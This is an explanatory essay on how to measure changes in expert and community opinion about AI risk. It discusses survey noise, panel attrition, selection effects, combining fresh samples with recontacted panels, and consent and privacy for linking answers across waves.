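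Wave 9, which ran in May and June 2026, included questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. The institute reported no within-person changes for Wave 9 or for Wave 10, which ran in June and July and is the subject of *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

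Repeating the catastrophe question would give much better evidence of changing concern than the impact scale does. Experts on the panel also estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 under different assumptions about AI progress, and the median estimate was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the institute linked each panellist's answers over time, it could tell whether someone had become more worried because they now expected faster progress or because they thought rapid progress would be more dangerous.

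### Telling real change from noisy answers

People can give different answers in two survey waves without changing their minds. Someone who expects AI to reach about level 8 may put slightly more weight on level 9 one month and on level 7 another, or misread the scale. The difference between a person's two answers includes this noise from both waves.

Suppose every panellist's view of AI's impact is fixed, but each answer varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 12% of panellists will seem to rise by more than a point and another 12% to fall by more than a point, which is close to the 15% and 11% in the real panel. Panellists write out their reasoning and can win prizes for accuracy, so their answers may well be less noisy than this,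 but we can't tell how noisy they are from two waves.

The averages are more reliable, because random errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. The panel began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters were experts. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the margin of error for the average change is about 0.12 points for the experts and about 0.23 for 60 superforecasters. Each group's average rose by more than its margin of error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the increases.

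A third wave can help separate lasting shifts from noise. For example, two panels of 100 people each might be asked whether AI should be the movement's top priority. In both panels, 50 people say yes in each of the first two waves, but between those waves nine people switch from yes to no and nine switch from no to yes.

In the first panel, nobody has changed their mind, and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer at any wave. In the second, everyone answers accurately, and 18 people have changed their minds for good. These are the numbers we would expect at the third wave:

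| | Noisy answers, fixed views | Accurate answers, changed views |
|---|---|---|
| Switched between the first and second waves | 18 | 18 |
| Of these, returned to their first answer at the third wave | 9 | 0 |
| All who switched between the second and third waves | 18 | 0 |

In the noisy panel, half of the 18 made their mistake at the first wave and half at the second. Most of those who made it at the second wave went back to their first answer at the third.

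Real panels will contain both noise and real change. Suppose 18 people switch and four of them go back. If nobody changes their mind between the second and third waves, those four returns imply that noise would make about 8% of people with fixed views switch between any two waves. Someone who has really changed their mind will show a switch unless noise hides it, which also happens 8% of the time. If c is the share who really changed their minds, then

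0.92c + 0.08(1 − c) = 0.18

and c is about 0.12. With only two waves, an analyst could have concluded that anywhere from none to 18 of the 100 had changed their minds, depending on how much noise they assumed.

This calculation assumes that people's errors at different waves are unrelated. It also can't distinguish a careless answer from a real conversion that wore off before the third wave. Organisers could check how much of the apparent change is error by asking some panellists the same question again after two weeks, when few would have changed their minds. The gap must be long enough for people to forget their exact answers. Otherwise, they may repeat those answers and make the question look more reliable than it is.

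A whole group can also move temporarily in the same direction. If an alarming AI release shortly before a wave makes everyone more worried for a month, averaging won't remove the effect. If the matched experts' average were still around 8.06 in a third wave in 2027, the rise would look lasting, whereas a return to 7.86 would suggest a temporary reaction.

Noise is particularly misleading when analysts follow only people who gave a certain first answer. In the noisy panel above, 50 people say yes at the first wave, but only 45 of them hold that view. At the second wave, we would expect 41 of the 50 to say yes. An analyst could report that 18% of supporters had changed their minds, although none had. For the same reason, the people who report the most worry in a first wave will tend to report less in the second.

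Murphy and colleagues mention that the 2022 ESPAI team also matched respondents to their 2016 answers, so a third linked answer may already exist for some AI researchers. If enough of the 49 people from the 2019 study took part again in 2022, their forecasts would show whether the apparent move towards later dates lasted.

### What a panel misses

Some panel members stop answering over time. The number of experts who completed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only another 4% between the second and third. At least two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters from the first wave also completed the eighth. The 2019 study, which had not signed people up in advance, matched only 14%.

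Even a loss of one-third could matter. If two-thirds of a group return and their average has risen by 0.20 points, an average fall of 0.40 among the missing third would cancel the rise. This would be surprising, but the returning panellists' answers can't rule it out. Organisers can at least compare the first answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. If the two groups started with similar views, it is more plausible that their views changed in similar ways.

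People who quit a panel have not necessarily quit the field. An economist who gets tired of monthly forecasting questions may keep studying AI. Counting everyone who stops answering as having left the field would exaggerate turnover, as matching respondents by email address did in the EA Survey.

People who agree to join a panel may be unusual from the start. Among respondents to the expert panel, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted these groups to match the invitees, the main results barely changed. That is reassuring, but weighting assumes that company staff who joined think like those who declined.

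Taking part can also change people's views. By the end of the eighth wave, a panellist who took 44 minutes over each survey had spent nearly six hours thinking about AI forecasts. Panellists can also see how their answers compare with other people's and, as events unfold, how accurate they were. These are sensible ways to improve forecasts, but they make panellists less like other experts. Some of the rise in expected impact might not have happened among people who were not surveyed every month.

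The other major gap in a panel is that it leaves out newcomers. In World B, where support for prioritising AI rose from 40% to 60% because of turnover, a panel of stayers would have shown 50% both times. That would have correctly shown that nobody had changed their mind, but missed the whole rise in the community. If the technical AI safety workforce keeps growing by about 21% a year, after three years at least 44% of it will be newcomers, whom a panel started today would miss.

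### A design that measures every term

Organisers can combine a fresh sample with a panel. At each wave they would survey the whole community as they do now, and ask respondents when they joined. They would also recontact a random selection of people who had answered the previous wave, whether or not those people were still involved. Each part supplies different terms of the identity:

| Quantity | Source |
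|---|---|
| Community's average at each wave (M1, M2) | Fresh samples |
| Entrants' share and average (e, N) | Joining dates in the second fresh sample |
| Stayers' averages (S1, S2) | Both answers from recontacted people who are still involved |
| Share who left (x) | Recontacted people who are no longer involved |
| Leavers' earlier average (L) | The same people's answers from the first wave |

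The follow-up of possible leavers can be very short, because the organisers already have their earlier ratings and only need to know whether they have left. A one-line email might be enough, or a public staff page for someone who works in AI safety. Asking why they left would be useful, but the reasons aren't needed for the algebra.

In World C, support also rose from 40% to 60%, but the stayers had become less supportive. Suppose the organisers recontact 40 of the 100 people from the first wave, and these happen to be perfectly representative. Their earlier answers are on record, so they don't have to remember them. Twenty are still members; ten of these supported the cause in the first wave and eight do now, a fall from 50% to 40%. The other 20 have left, and six of them (30%) had supported the cause. In the second fresh sample, half of the members are new, and 80% of the new members support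 the cause. The stayers' term is −10 points, the entry term is 0.5 × (80 − 40) = +20, and the exit term is 0.5 × (50 − 30) = +10, which add up to the observed 20-point rise.

This design lets the organisers check their results in two ways. First, they can compare the sum of the three terms with the change in the published average. The terms come partly from the panel and partly from the fresh samples, so a large gap means something has gone wrong, perhaps in who responded. Second, they can estimate the stayers' current average both from the recontacted people and from long-standing members in the fresh sample. If the recontacted group is noticeably more worried, repeated questioning or selective dropout may be the reason.

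The recontacted group does not need to be huge. Suppose 300 stayers answer twice, and 14% become supporters while 4% stop being supporters. The net change is ten points, with a margin of error just under five points. If the organisers instead compared two separate samples of 300 stayers, with support near 50%, the margin would be about eight points. Linking each person's answers improves precision because most people give the same answer twice, so differences between individuals cancel out.

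The organisers could ask each new sample to return for two more waves and then leave the panel. This would provide the third answer needed to detect noise, bring newcomers into the panel and limit each person to three waves. The waves would need to be reasonably close together, because at the EA Survey's recent pace of one every two years, people would have to stay in touch for four years.

AI Impacts could do this more easily than Rethink Priorities, because publication lists show who has left ESPAI's population, even if they never reply. Rethink Priorities would depend on replies. If 16 of 40 recontacted EA members confirm that they are still involved, 14 say they have left and 10 don't answer, the share who left could be between 35% and 60%. Neither organisation would learn much about people who ignore every survey, since they would appear in neither the panel nor the fresh sample.

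### Consent and linking codes

Before linking any responses, organisers should ask for separate consent to link answers across waves and to send a follow-up email. They should mention that the follow-up will also go to people who have left the community. Some respondents will refuse, but organisers can use their first-wave answers to check whether their views differ from those of people who agreed.

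If organisers already have email addresses, they can give each person a random code and store the answers under it. A separate file connects codes to addresses, and only the person who sends the invitations needs access to it. The organisers can delete the file when the study ends.

In an anonymous survey with an open link, respondents can build their own code from facts that don't change, such as the day of the month they were born and the first letters of a parent's name and of their first school. They enter the same facts at the next wave. However, if a code uses four facts and people reproduce each one correctly 95% of the time, only 81% of the full codes will match. Accepting codes that differ in one fact recovers most of the rest but risks linking two different people.

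Self-made codes are also less private than they look, especially in a small community where people know one another's birthdays. Survey organizers can reduce the risk by basing codes on facts that friends are unlikely to know, scrambling the codes before storing them, and keeping individual linked answers out of public datasets.
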